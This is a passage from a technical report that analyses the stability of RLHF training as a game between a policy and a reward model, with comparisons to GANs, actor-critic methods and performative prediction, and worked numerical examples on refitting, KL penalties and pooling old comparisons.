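The discriminator now only has to learn p̃_φ, an estimate of the data's density. The best estimate is p_data, whatever the generator does. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training much more stable, and the Jacobian supports this suggestion. Each example's contribution to the discriminator's update is proportional to p_data(y) − p̃_φ(y), which is zero for every example at the optimum, so the coupling vanishes there.

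This discriminator still only separates real examples from generated ones, and no person judges anything. So the fixed target removes the coupling, and human labels are one way to supply it. The method suits language models because they can calculate the probability of their own outputs, which most image generators cannot do. Finn and colleagues point out that a developer who can calculate this probability could also skip the discriminator and train the generator directly to give the real examples a high probability.

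### Learning from comparisons

In practice the reward model usually learns from pairs of responses. For one pair, Gauthier and colleagues give the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as

(P_φ − P*) ∇_φ[r_φ(y) − r_φ(y′)]

where P_φ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers y to y′, and P* is the true probability. If the reward model predicts 80% and only 65% of labellers choose y, the error factor is 0.15. If it predicts 65%, the factor is zero. Disagreement between labellers therefore creates no coupling by itself, provided there are enough votes for the noise to average out.

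If the policy writes y and a fixed reference policy writes y′, the coupling block becomes

−E[(P_φ − P*) ∇_φ(r_φ(y) − r_φ(y′)) (∇_θ log π_θ(y))ᵀ]

When the current policy writes both responses, θ affects both, and Gauthier and colleagues note that this adds another term. Swapping y and y′ reverses the signs of both the error and the score difference, so the added term equals the original and the block doubles. The block is still zero when the predictions are right.

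Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 10 to every score does not change any prediction, so the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and nothing restores the level if it shifts. This is harmless because the policy's update does not depend on the level either.

### How much error is too much

No real reward model is exact. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the policy's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the squared-error version of the coupling block c, gives

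‖c‖ ≤ ε · √( E_θ[‖∇_φ r_φ‖² ‖∇_θ log π_θ‖²] )

With the gradients held fixed, the ceiling on the coupling is proportional to the error.

For zero-sum games, Mescheder and colleagues proved that the imaginary part of an eigenvalue can never exceed the size of the coupling block. Their argument extends to general-sum games if we first rescale one player's parameters, and the limit becomes

|Im λ| ≤ √( ‖b‖ · ‖c‖ )

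where b is the upper-right block. Reducing the reward model's error a hundredfold therefore lowers the ceiling on rotation only tenfold. For a reward model of fixed size, the error from having too few labels typically shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving this ceiling would take about sixteen times as many labels.

The effect of a small rotation depends on the damping. Suppose each player has one parameter, with b = 1 and c = −0.01. If a = d = −1, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 0.1i, and the displacement almost disappears long before it completes a turn. If a = d = −0.01, they are −0.01 ± 0.1i, and 53% of the displacement remains after each turn. If a = −1 and d = −0.01, there is no rotation. An error that has no visible effect in one loop could thus produce visible circling in another, especially if both players return to equilibrium slowly and at similar rates.

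### Where the result stops

This argument holds only near the equilibrium. In the labelled Dirac-GAN, at θ = 1 and φ = 1.5, the reward model outputs 1.5 times the correct value for every score. The coupling there is −1, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about −1.5 ± 0.87i. This example still converges because its reward model is so simple. With a large network and a large initial error, the loop may never reach the region where the eigenvalues become real.

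Weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls the reward model's parameters towards zero, prevents an exact fit because prediction errors have to balance the pull at equilibrium. In the labelled example, a weight decay of 0.01 lowers φ from 1 to about 0.995 and leaves a coupling of about 0.01. This coupling has the same sign as b, so it doesn't cause rotation here, though it could have the opposite sign in other reward models.

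Gaps in the labels are a more serious problem. If a combination of parameters has no effect on the scores of the policy's current outputs, its eigenvalue is zero and refitting does not correct it. A language model gives every possible output some probability, but a finite batch of labels covers only a tiny fraction of those outputs.

Gauthier and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the reward model is linear and the policy produces a single output per round, the one that maximises the current reward model's score minus a penalty for the output's size. They prove that the policy never leaves its starting direction. This part of the proof works for any label function, though theirs has a single peak, which a linear model cannot represent.

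Suppose an output is a pair of numbers, its true score is their sum, and its penalty is half the sum of their squares. The best output is (1, 1). If the initial reward model rewards only the first number, the loop settles at (1, 0). The reward model is then exactly right about the only output the policy produces, but the policy's true score is 1 instead of 2. This happens even though the labels are accurate, the reward model could represent them perfectly, and training doesn't cycle. A policy that occasionally varied the second number would soon collect the labels needed to correct the mistake.

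A less rigid policy exposes the hidden errors one after another. Gauthier and colleagues describe how the policy exploits an overestimate, the next refit corrects it, and by then the policy has moved to another region that the labels cover poorly. This process differs from rotation around an equilibrium, and it can run out of errors if the reward model keeps its earlier corrections.

The KL penalty limits how long an error can go undetected. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a learner that follows its current estimates, with no bonus for trying uncertain outputs. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against the best policy grows only as log T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The proof relies on the KL penalty keeping the probabilities of every policy that could be optimal within a bounded ratio of the reference policy's. Earlier policies must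 therefore occasionally produce the outputs that later policies favour.

"Occasionally" can still mean very rarely. If scores run from 0 to 1, the ratio can approach e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, if one output scores 1 and all others score 0, the best policy can produce that output half the time even though the reference policy produces it about once in 22,000 samples.

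A simulation by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that the reward model's capacity and memory both matter. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true score had a single peak, and each setting ran for 4,000 rounds with five random seeds. With a small neural network as the reward model, the policy stayed far from the peak. Using a network with layers eight times as wide largely fixed this, as did keeping every past sample for the small network. Enlarging the small network's store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

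Both remedies should reduce the reward model's errors, which fits the coupling formula, but the experiment tracked true scores, not rotation. The training paths appeared to oscillate when Gauthier and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, but the true score did not. They also found negative curvature in the reward model's loss at all 81 points they checked along one run. The loss cannot have negative curvature when the reward model has no error on its training data, so that run never reached the conditions under which the coupling disappears.

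### What the scorer can still do at the end

The ideal discriminator outputs ½ for every image, so it predicts no better than chance and its scores no longer rank one image above another. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that the discriminator has to keep pace with the generator during training. Training the generator for too long against an outdated discriminator can lead to mode collapse.

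An ideal reward model ends with r_φ = U. The best policy against it gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(U(y)/β), and the scores still differ across outputs. A response that scores 3 still has a predicted 88% chance of beating one that scores 1. If the policy drifts from this optimum, J falls and the policy's own gradient moves it back, whereas a generator facing an ideal discriminator has no such gradient. The developer can also train the policy against an exact reward model indefinitely without a refit.

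Adversarial training can also leave behind a useful scorer if the discriminator has the right structure. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* builds on the design by Finn and colleagues to infer a reward from expert demonstrations. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), part of the trained discriminator recovers the optimal advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. Developers can extract a reward from it.

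A reward model can still become less useful for predicting labellers' choices. With a weak KL penalty, the policy concentrates on outputs that score about equally well. Labellers who compare two of these outputs will split almost evenly, so even a perfect reward model can predict their choices little better than chance. That model would still give bad outputs low scores, but the new comparisons contain almost no evidence about bad outputs. A developer who fits each reward model only to the latest comparisons could therefore lose what earlier models had learned, which is a good reason to keep the old labels.

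## Objectives that are only partly opposed

Fixed labels remove the coupling only where the reward model is accurate. Elsewhere, each refit changes the scores that the policy trains against. Suppose labellers would score an answer at 3. If the reward model gives it 5, correcting the error lowers the policy's reward by two points. If the reward model gives it 1, the correction reduces the prediction error and also raises the policy's reward by two points, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

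### When refitting opposes the policy

The sign of the error also fixes the sign of the coupling. Imagine a reward model that stores a separate score r(y) for every output and learns by squared error, as in the earlier Jacobian. The score of y then changes at the rate −π_θ(y)(r(y) − U(y)). With one policy parameter θ, the two coupling entries for that output are

b = dπ_θ(y)/dθ and c = −(r(y) − U(y)) · dπ_θ(y)/dθ

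and their product is

bc = −(r(y) − U(y)) · (dπ_θ(y)/dθ)²

The product is negative, as rotation requires, when the reward model overrates an output. When the reward model underrates an output, the product is positive and the two players reinforce each other. As the policy produces the output more often, the output receives more labels and its score rises faster, which leads the policy to produce it even more often. This stops when the score reaches U(y).

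Opposition of this kind need not lead to circling. Suppose a policy without a KL penalty starts by choosing between answers A and B with probability ½ each. B's score is fixed at 0. Labellers would score A at −1, but the reward model starts it at 1. The eigenvalues at this point are −0.25 ± 0.25i, so neighbouring training paths twist around each other. But A's score only falls, approaching −1. The policy moves towards A until that score drops below zero, then shifts permanently towards B. A discriminator's score for an image has no such floor, because it keeps falling as long as the generator produces the image more and more often.

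Pairwise comparisons produce both effects at once. If the reward model overrates y relative to y′, and again stores a separate score for each response, the Bradley–Terry gradient lowers r(y) and raises r(y′) by the same amount. The refit therefore opposes a policy moving towards y and helps one moving towards y′.

### Which gains the policy keeps

Pfau and Vinyals recast a GAN as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the true reward. If real and generated images appear equally often, every actor receives an average reward of 0.5 regardless of what it generates, so the true policy gradient is zero everywhere. The critic therefore eventually removes every gain the actor makes in the critic's score. The critic cannot learn from examples alone that the actor has no effect on the reward, because examples do not distinguish features that cause reward from features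 that merely accompany it.

In RLHF, the policy can keep some of its gain in reward after the reward model is refitted. Suppose the policy's answers change, and the reward model scores the new answers higher by Δr, while labellers would score them higher by ΔU. After an accurate refit, the policy keeps ΔU and loses Δr − ΔU. In Pfau and Vinyals's environment, ΔU is always zero, so the policy loses all of Δr.

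A reward model might, for example, have learned to favour citations because the accurate answers in its training data happened to contain more of them. Suppose it predicts a gain of one point for adding citations. If the policy adds useful ones that labellers value at 0.8 points, most of the gain remains after the reward model is refitted. If it adds irrelevant ones that labellers ignore, refitting removes the whole gain. RLHF thus resembles the GAN environment for features that only accompanied good answers in the past, but not for features that labellers value.

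When the current policy writes both responses in every comparison, its average win rate is exactly 50%, however good it becomes. This similarity to GAN training is misleading. A better response still wins more than half of its comparisons, so the policy can improve its chances against a frozen copy of itself. A GAN actor has no equivalent way to raise its true reward.

Reusing old generated images can also cause a problem in GAN training that reusing old human comparisons does not cause when refitting a reward model. Pfau and Vinyals tried keeping a store of previously generated images for the discriminator, but could not get a GAN to reproduce even simple distributions correctly in the long run. A likely reason is that the discriminator then compares real images with a mixture of images from past and present generators, which changes its optimal output.

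The argument is less reassuring near the policy's optimum, where small changes to the policy bring almost no true gain after the KL penalty. If the reward model still predicts a substantial gain there, nearly all of it is error, and an accurate refit removes it. The policy and the reward model can therefore remain opposed in the region where the eigenvalues determine whether training settles, although the policy's own pull towards its optimum still provides some damping.

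Actor-critic methods also have a reputation for instability, even though their two objectives are normally complementary. According to Pfau and Vinyals, a poor critic does no systematic harm if it only provides a baseline to subtract from observed rewards. If the actor trains directly on the critic's values, problems like those of GANs can appear. An RLHF policy trains directly on the reward model's scores, so it is at greater risk of these problems.

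### Why a general-sum game can still rotate

With one parameter per player, the earlier condition for rotation can be written as

(a − d)² + 4bc < 0

Being zero-sum requires b + c = 0, which is a different condition. The following table shows how little we can infer about one condition from the other. The first two rows are examples from Gidel and colleagues, with signs reversed to describe movement, and the third is from Chasnov and colleagues.

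| Game | a | d | b | c | (a − d)² + 4bc | Eigenvalues | Movement after a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-sum | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | ±i | A closed loop |
| General-sum | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1, −2 | Back without circling |
| Potential | −0.4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4.36 | about 0.34, −1.74 | Runaway |
| Zero-sum | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | about −0.5 ± 0.87i | A spiral inwards |
| The same zero-sum game, with φ learning five times as fast | 0 | −5 | −1 | 5 | 5 | about −1.38, −3.62 | Back without circling |

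The potential game shows that a game can be less stable when it is not zero-sum. Each player is at a strict optimum of its own objective while the other stays fixed, yet a small disturbance grows. Chasnov and colleagues found that this cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

The last two rows have identical payoffs. Speeding up the second player multiplies c and d by five, which strengthens the coupling but increases the difference between a and d even more. For this game, the rotation stops when φ learns at least four times as fast as θ.

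Even the distinction between zero-sum and general-sum coupling depends partly on units. If b = −1 and c = 4, measuring θ in units half as large changes them to −2 and 2, which is zero-sum coupling. The change of units doesn't affect the eigenvalues. So, to first order, any two-parameter game whose b and c have opposite signs has the same rotation, or lack of it, as some game with zero-sum coupling.

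### The non-saturating GAN

GAN training is no longer zero-sum when the generator uses the usual non-saturating loss. In the Dirac-GAN, where θ is the generated number and φ is the discriminator's slope, the original generator lowers f(φθ), while the non-saturating generator raises f(−φθ). With the non-saturating generator, the two players' payoffs add up to f(φθ) + f(−φθ), apart from a constant. This sum would stay fixed in a zero-sum game, but here it is about −1.39 when φθ = 0 and −2.25 when φθ = 2.

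The updates are

dθ/dt = −φ f′(−φθ) and dφ/dt = θ f′(φθ)

At the equilibrium, both derivatives of f equal f′(0) = ½, as they did with the original loss. This gives a = d = 0, b = −½ and c = ½, so Mescheder and colleagues obtained the same eigenvalues as before, ±0.5i.

The change does have an effect further out. For the standard f, their expression for the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

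d(θ² + φ²)/dt = −2θφ tanh(θφ/2)

The right-hand side is never positive, so the parameters gradually spiral inwards instead of staying on a circle, as they did under the original loss. But close to equilibrium, the right-hand side is about −(θφ)², which shrinks with the fourth power of the distance from equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this distance falls only as 1/√t. If we average over each turn, the distance takes about 190 turns to fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and about 760 more to halve again.

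With finite simultaneous steps, the parameters do not converge. They keep circling the equilibrium at the distance where the outward drift from a step size h balances the weak inward pull. By the same averaging, this distance is roughly √(2h), or about 0.45 for h = 0.1.

### An actor that can earn its reward

The non-saturating generator still has no true reward to gain, so a defender of Pfau and Vinyals's argument could set that example aside. The next one is harder to dismiss. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, let an actor choose a number θ between −1 and 1 and receive the reward −θ²/5. The best choice is θ = 0, and every step towards it earns a real improvement. The critic predicts the reward as φθ, a straight line through the origin. The two objectives are

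J = φθ and L = (φθ + θ²/5)²

and ordinary gradient training follows

dθ/dt = φ and dφ/dt = −2θ²(φ + θ/5)

Zheng and colleagues found that the parameters eventually converge to θ = φ = 0, but cycle markedly before they do. Suppose θ is positive and the critic's slope, φ, has just become negative. The actor moves left towards the optimum at zero. But the critic's update contains the factor θ², so the critic almost stops learning as the actor gets close. The slope is still negative when the actor reaches zero, so the actor overshoots into negative numbers. There the critic predicts a positive reward, which is an overestimate. The critic corrects its slope, and the actor turns back and overshoots again.

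The Jacobian at the equilibrium is uninformative, because every entry except b is zero. It is more useful to apply the test along the way. When the critic predicts the reward of the current action correctly, φ = −θ/5, and the entries are

a = 0, b = 1, c = −2θ²/5, d = −2θ²

Rotation occurs when 4θ⁴ − 8θ²/5 is negative, which happens when θ is within about 0.63 of the optimum but not exactly on it. The coupling exists even though the critic's prediction for the current action is exact, because its predictions for neighbouring actions are wrong. The critic's slope is −θ/5, while the true reward's is −2θ/5.

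Combining the two updates gives a single equation for the action:

d²θ/dt² + 2θ² dθ/dt + (2/5)θ³ = 0

This describes a weight on a spring, with friction 2θ². Friction always removes energy, so the actor settles, but the friction fades near the equilibrium. A full cycle shrinks swings of 0.1 on each side by nearly a fifth, but swings of 0.01 by only about 2%. In the long run the swings again shrink as 1/√t, as slowly as in the non-saturating Dirac-GAN. The actor therefore still circled, even though it could earn a true reward.

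### Following the total derivative

Ordinary training treats the critic as fixed when it updates the actor. Zheng and colleagues instead treated the two as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and allows for the follower's best response. With the actor as leader, its update becomes the total derivative of J, which includes the effect of θ on the critic:

∇_θ J − (∇²_φθ L)ᵀ (∇²_φφ L)⁻¹ ∇_φ J

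In the example, the pieces are ∇_θ J = φ, ∇_φ J = θ, ∇²_φφ L = 2θ² and ∇²_φθ L = 4φθ + 6θ²/5. Away from θ = 0, the actor's update works out as

dθ/dt = φ − (2φ + 3θ/5) = −φ − 3θ/5

The entry b has changed from 1 to −1, and a from 0 to −3/5. When the critic fits the current action, c is still −2θ²/5, so bc is now positive and rotation is impossible. The new a also pulls the actor directly towards zero. With the critic fitted, the update equals −2θ/5, the slope of the true reward. Consistent with this, the cycling disappeared completely in the simulation by Zheng and colleagues.

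Refitting the critic instantly would also end the cycling here, without any change to the actor's update rule. The actor would then follow −θ/5, which is half the true slope but has the right sign. This works only if the actor takes small steps between refits. If it trained against each frozen critic until it reached the end of its range, it would jump between −1 and 1 indefinitely.

In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that the total derivative equals the gradient of the true expected reward if the critic stores a separate value for every state and action and trains on data from the current policy that cover all of them. The correction steers the actor away from overrated actions and toward underrated ones. Gauthier and colleagues derived a similar correction for a policy's effect on its reward model.

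The benefits are less clear with neural networks. Zheng and colleagues tested three actor-critic algorithms on simulated control tasks, and the versions with the actor as leader always did at least as well as the originals, though training took about twice as long. On all the tasks except the simplest, they added a stabilising constant of 500 to the critic's second derivatives, and a large constant moves the total derivative back towards the ordinary gradient. They also measured rewards rather than rotation on these tasks, so the improvements may have had another cause.

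Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit from their Stackelberg version of the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm. Their theorem does not cover neural-network critics, but even in a small grid world, where the critic could store separate values, their version did no better than one of the ordinary methods. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating how changing the policy would alter the data, since samples already collected do not change with the policy.

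### Why entropy has a similar effect

Soft actor-critic adds an entropy bonus to the actor's objective, which rewards it for varying its actions. Zheng and colleagues added this bonus to their example and found that ordinary and Stackelberg training both converged quickly and behaved similarly. They suggested that the bonus makes the game better conditioned, which may also explain why the total derivative improved soft actor-critic less than the other algorithms.

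Varied actions also keep the critic learning. Suppose the actor draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean θ and a fixed standard deviation s. Most actions are nonzero even when θ is zero, so the critic still gets useful data. Ignoring the limits on the actor's range, the Jacobian at the equilibrium has a = 0, b = 1, c = −6s²/5 and d = −2s². With s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are about −0.25 ± 0.49i, so the system still rotates around the equilibrium, but only 4% of a displacement remains after one turn.

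A penalty on the actor can stop the rotation itself. Subtracting kθ²/2 from the actor's objective in the original example, with no random variation, sets a to −k. Near the equilibrium, c and d are nearly zero, so (a − d)² + 4bc approaches k², which is positive when k > 0.

The KL penalty in RLHF can damp the rotation in two ways. It equals an entropy bonus of strength β plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference policy. The entropy bonus keeps the policy's outputs varied, so the labels cover more of them, and the penalty as a whole pulls the policy back towards the reference. The amount of damping depends on β and on the reward model, and a small β may leave the rotation almost undamped.

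## A worked example with honest labels and a reward model that is too simple

Fixed labels remove the coupling only if the reward model can reproduce them. In the following example, the labels are accurate and consistent, but the reward model is too simple to fit them. The calculation is original to this report and small enough to check by hand.

Suppose that a policy's answers differ only in length, measured on a scale where the reference policy averages 0. The policy draws the length y from a bell curve with mean θ and standard deviation s. Training can change θ but not s. Labellers like one length, a, best of all, and would score an answer

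U(y) = −½(y − a)²

Here a is the ideal length, not an entry of the game Jacobian. The reward model is a straight line, r_φ(y) = φ·y, so it can represent "longer is better" or "shorter is better", and by how much, but not that an intermediate length is best.

In each round the policy writes pairs of answers, and labellers report how much better one is than the other. The true difference is

U(y₁) − U(y₂) = (y₁ − y₂) · (a − (y₁ + y₂)/2)

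and the reward model predicts φ·(y₁ − y₂). A single pair would therefore be fitted perfectly by a slope equal to a minus the pair's midpoint. The midpoints average θ, and with a bell curve the gap between two lengths is independent of their midpoint, so least squares gives

φ = a − θ

This is also the slope of the policy's true average score, −½(θ − a)² − ½s². The two slopes match because the reward model belongs to a class of "compatible" critics that Pfau and Vinyals mention. These critics are linear in the gradient of the policy and give an unbiased policy gradient once fully fitted. A straight line is compatible with a bell curve whose mean is the only parameter. A freshly fitted reward model therefore points the policy in exactly the right direction, but its slope becomes out of date when the policy moves.

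### A reward model that lags behind

Let both players take very small steps, with no KL penalty:

dθ/dt = φ and dφ/dt = −κ(φ − (a − θ))

The constant κ is the refitting speed, or how quickly the slope approaches its best value compared with how quickly the policy moves. The only equilibrium is θ = a and φ = 0, so if the loop settles, it settles in the right place. The game Jacobian is the same everywhere:

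| | per unit change in θ | per unit change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the policy's update | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the reward model's update | −κ | −κ |

As in a GAN, the top-left entry is zero because the reward model gives every length the same score at the equilibrium. The bottom-left entry is nonzero even though the labels never change, because the reward model is a straight line and its errors can only cancel on average.

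The eigenvalues are

λ = −κ/2 ± √(κ²/4 − κ)

By the rotation criterion, the parameters circle when κ is below 4.

| κ | Eigenvalues | Movement after a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about −1.13, −8.87 | Back without circling |
| 4 | −2, −2 | Back without circling |
| 1 | about −0.5 ± 0.87i | A spiral, with under 3% of the swing left after one turn |
| 0.01 | about −0.005 ± 0.1i | A spiral that loses about 27% of its swing per turn |

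At κ = 10 the slope is nearly always up to date. The policy approaches a at a rate of about 1.13, close to the rate of 1 under instant refitting, and the other eigenvalue gives the rate at which the slope catches up. At κ = 1 the policy overshoots visibly but soon settles. At κ = 0.01 the loop behaves much like a GAN, and its oscillation shrinks less per turn than that of the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty of 0.1, which shrinks by 47%.

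Combining the two equations shows why lag matters so much:

d²θ/dt² + κ dθ/dt + κ(θ − a) = 0

This behaves like a weight on a spring whose friction and stiffness are both κ. Cutting κ from 1 to 0.01 makes the friction a hundred times weaker but the swings only about nine times slower, so friction shrinks each swing far less.

Unlike the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, this loop has some friction at any refitting speed above zero. It also converges under simultaneous finite steps of any size below 1 when κ is below 4. The friction comes from the variety in the policy's outputs. If the reward model descends half the mean squared error with learning rate η, then κ = 2ηs². When the policy's answers vary half as much in length, the reward model therefore learns a quarter as fast. The loop could begin to circle as the policy's outputs become more alike, even if it didn't at first.

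Having the policy anticipate the refit, as Zheng and colleagues did with their total derivative, backfires in this example. After a refit the policy's average reward would be (a − θ)·θ, which is highest at θ = a/2, so the policy would stop halfway to the ideal length. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the line's score of 0 for length 0 is arbitrary. But an anticipating policy is optimized as if that score were meaningful, and it stays short of the ideal length because that keeps the slope steep.

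### Going too far in one round

Developers usually train the policy for thousands of steps between refits, so we now assume that each player optimizes fully on its turn. The developer fits the slope exactly, then trains the policy to its optimum for that slope with a KL penalty of strength β.

For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². (Gauthier and colleagues used a squared cost on the output in their simulations, and proved that it is what a KL penalty becomes when the policy has almost no randomness.) The best policy is then the reference curve shifted by gφ, where

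g = s²/β

A weak penalty or a widely varying policy gives a large g, and so a long move for any given slope.

Suppose first that each round's reference is the previous round's policy. The new mean is θ + g(a − θ), so every round multiplies the distance from the ideal length by 1 − g:

| g | Error multiplied by | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Approaches from one side |
| 1 | 0 | Arrives in one round |
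| 1.5 | −0.5 | Overshoots, but by half as much each time |
| 2 | −1 | Jumps between two lengths for ever |
| 3 | −2 | Overshoots by twice as much each time |

The loop overshoots when g > 1 and diverges when g > 2, even though every label is accurate and every fit is the best available.

Many developers instead keep the original model as the reference in every round. With that reference at 0, the rule becomes

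θ_next = g(a − θ)

The resting point is now ga/(1 + g), which is short of a because the penalty limits how far the policy moves. This point is the right compromise between the true score and the penalty, so a correct reward model would lead to the same mean. But each round multiplies the gap between the policy's mean and this point by −g, so the loop diverges when g is above 1. For g = 3 and a = 1, the resting point is 0.75, and the policy's mean goes from 0 to 3, then −6, then 21.

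The first move is an ordinary case of overoptimisation. At θ = 0 the slope is 1, so the reward model predicts a gain of 3 from moving to θ = 3. The true average score rises until the policy passes 1 and then falls, ending 1.5 points below where it began. The second move is larger because the fresh labels were collected far from the ideal length, so the refitted reward model correctly has a steep slope in the other direction. In this example, overoptimisation within rounds and cycling between rounds both happen because the policy follows a locally correct slope too far. Gao and colleagues assumed, when estimating the benefit of refitting, that the distances covered in successive rounds add up, but in this loop they largely cancel.

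A developer can shorten the moves by strengthening the KL penalty or by stopping the policy's training early. A less obvious remedy is to refit the reward model only part of the way. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data on which developers next train them, and treats full retraining and single gradient steps as separate procedures. In the length example, suppose each refit moves the slope only a fraction k of the way to its new best value, while the policy still trains to its optimum against the fixed reference. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − k(1 + g), so the loop converges whenever k is below 2/(1 + g). With g = 3, any k below ½ works, and k = ¼ brings the policy to its resting point in a single correction.

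Slow refitting steadies the loop here but caused the circling in the earlier result because the policy moves differently in the two cases. When the policy moves in small steps, a slow reward model leaves it following an outdated slope past the ideal length. When the policy jumps straight to its optimum for the current slope, a slow reward model limits how far it jumps. In both versions, the loop is steady if one player moves only a little while the other catches up.

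### Keeping the old comparisons

So far each refit has used only the latest round's comparisons. If the developer keeps all of them, with the same number from every round, the best slope becomes a minus the average of all the policy means so far. With the fixed reference,

θ_next = g(a − average of past θ)

For g = 3 and a = 1:

| Comparisons used | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
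|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0 | 3 | −6 | 21 | −60 | 183 |
| Last two rounds | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 4.13 | −4.31 |
| All rounds | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After the first refit, the pooled data include comparisons from both sides of the ideal length. Their slopes partly cancel, so the next move is shorter. When there are already n rounds of data, adding another multiplies the distance between the average and the resting point by (n − g)/(n + 1). This factor is between 0 and 1 once n exceeds g, so pooling converges for every g.

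However, the policy may swing widely before it settles. With g = 10, the means run 0, 10, −40, 110, −190, 230 before they start to come back, and the policy reaches its resting point of 0.91 only on the eleventh refit. The latest-round rule would have taken it past 90,000 by the fifth refit, but moving even a fraction as far as 230 would probably make a real policy useless, so pooling still needs a sensible limit on each round.

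If the developer uses only the last w rounds, the loop converges when g is below w, so for g = 3, four rounds are enough but two are not. The general guarantees are weaker. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on the latest data converges when a feedback factor, the counterpart of g, is below 1, and that this limit is the best possible under their assumptions. Averaging the last two rounds raised the guaranteed limit only to about 1.155. The length example does better because its successive errors always point in opposite directions and cancel. In a simulated credit-scoring problem, Khorsandi and colleagues found that using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the shift in loss that each new model caused, with smaller further gains from using more rounds.

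Old comparisons also add lag, because they describe where the policy used to be. This shows up when the reference is the previous policy, so that the moves accumulate. With g = 0.5 and a = 1, fitting to the latest round halves the error each time and never overshoots. Fitting to all rounds keeps the slope positive long after the policy has passed the ideal length, and the mean climbs to 1.52 on the seventh refit before it turns back. The swings eventually die out, but the number of rounds must grow about sixteenfold each time their size halves.

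Adding a fixed batch of old data can make the process converge, but to the wrong length. Suppose a share q of the comparisons comes from the current policy and the rest always comes from the original one. The error is then multiplied by −gq instead of −g, so with g = 3 the process converges for any q below one third. But the resting point moves to ga/(1 + gq). At q = ¼ it is 1.71, well past the ideal length, because longer answers were better than the original ones and the old comparisons still correctly reflect that. With a growing pool this bias disappears, since the early rounds make up an ever smaller share of the data.

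### The link with fictitious play

Pooling resembles fictitious play, a learning rule from game theory in which each player chooses its best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to GANs. In one example, the data are 75% zeros and 25% ones. If each network trains to its optimum in turn, the generator alternates forever, producing only zeros in one round and only ones in the next. If each network instead trains against all past versions of the other, the generator still produces only zeros or only ones in each round, but the average over rounds converges to 25% ones. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that the average of the generators converges to the data distribution, assuming the networks have enough capacity.

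In the length example, both the policy and its average converge because the KL penalty makes the policy's response proportional to the slope. As the slope approaches its resting value, the policy does too. If a hard limit on length replaced the penalty, the policy would jump to the longest or shortest permitted answer in every round, depending on the sign of the slope, and only its average would approach a. A developer using this loop would have to deploy a mixture of past policies.

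Pooling comparisons lets the reward model learn from earlier rounds, but the policy still trains against only the latest reward model. Pfau and Vinyals noted the same limitation in actor-critic methods, where a critic can learn from the actor's old actions, but an actor cannot reuse the old critics' gradients because those applied to different actions. Here, a developer could store the old reward models and use them to score new answers. Training the policy against the average of all past reward models, each fitted to its own round, gives the same sequence as pooling, because the average of the slopes a − θ is a minus the average of θ. With curved or nonlinear reward models, the two methods would differ.

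### Giving the reward model a curve

All of these remedies manage the consequences of a reward model that is too simple. Now add a quadratic term:

r(y) = φ₁y + φ₂y²

With noiseless labels, two pairs with different midpoints are enough to determine both coefficients, φ₁ = a and φ₂ = −½. The reward model now equals U apart from a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. The labels and the policy's starting point are the same as before.

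With the fixed reference, g = 3 and a = 1, the policy moves from 0 to 0.75 in one round. Refitting the reward model on the new outputs gives the same coefficients, so the policy stays there. The policy doesn't overshoot at any g, because the reward model predicts how the slope will change, and the policy stops where the true gain no longer outweighs the penalty. With small steps, the exact fit makes the eigenvalues near the equilibrium real, however slowly the reward model learns, and the curve gives the policy its own pull back towards a.

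Estimating the extra term requires data that reveal the curve, which a policy with little variety does not supply. If the labels are noisy and the policy's spread s halves, estimating the slope to the same accuracy takes four times as many comparisons, and estimating the curvature takes sixteen times as many. A reward model with enough capacity to represent the curve can therefore still behave like a straight line when its data cover too narrow a range to show the curve.

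An accurate reward model can create that shortage if training can change the policy's variance as well as its mean. With a fixed reference, the best policy against U has variance s²/(1 + g), and further rounds don't change it. But if each round's reference is the previous policy, the variance after n rounds is s²/(1 + ng), which shrinks towards zero. The loop doesn't cycle, but the policy approaches one that always writes answers of the same length.

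Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When preferences follow a consistent ranking and the reference is always the latest policy, all the probability ends up on the top-ranked response. Anchoring the policy to a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, though aggressive updates can still bring the policy close to it.

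### What one dimension leaves out

In this example, U has the same curvature everywhere, so a single g describes the whole loop. If labellers were twice as sensitive to length on some prompts, g would effectively double there, and the same KL penalty could give a stable loop on one kind of prompt and an unstable one on another. The scores in the example also have no lower limit. If they were bounded, the best slope would be bounded too, so an unstable loop would oscillate over a limited range instead of diverging.

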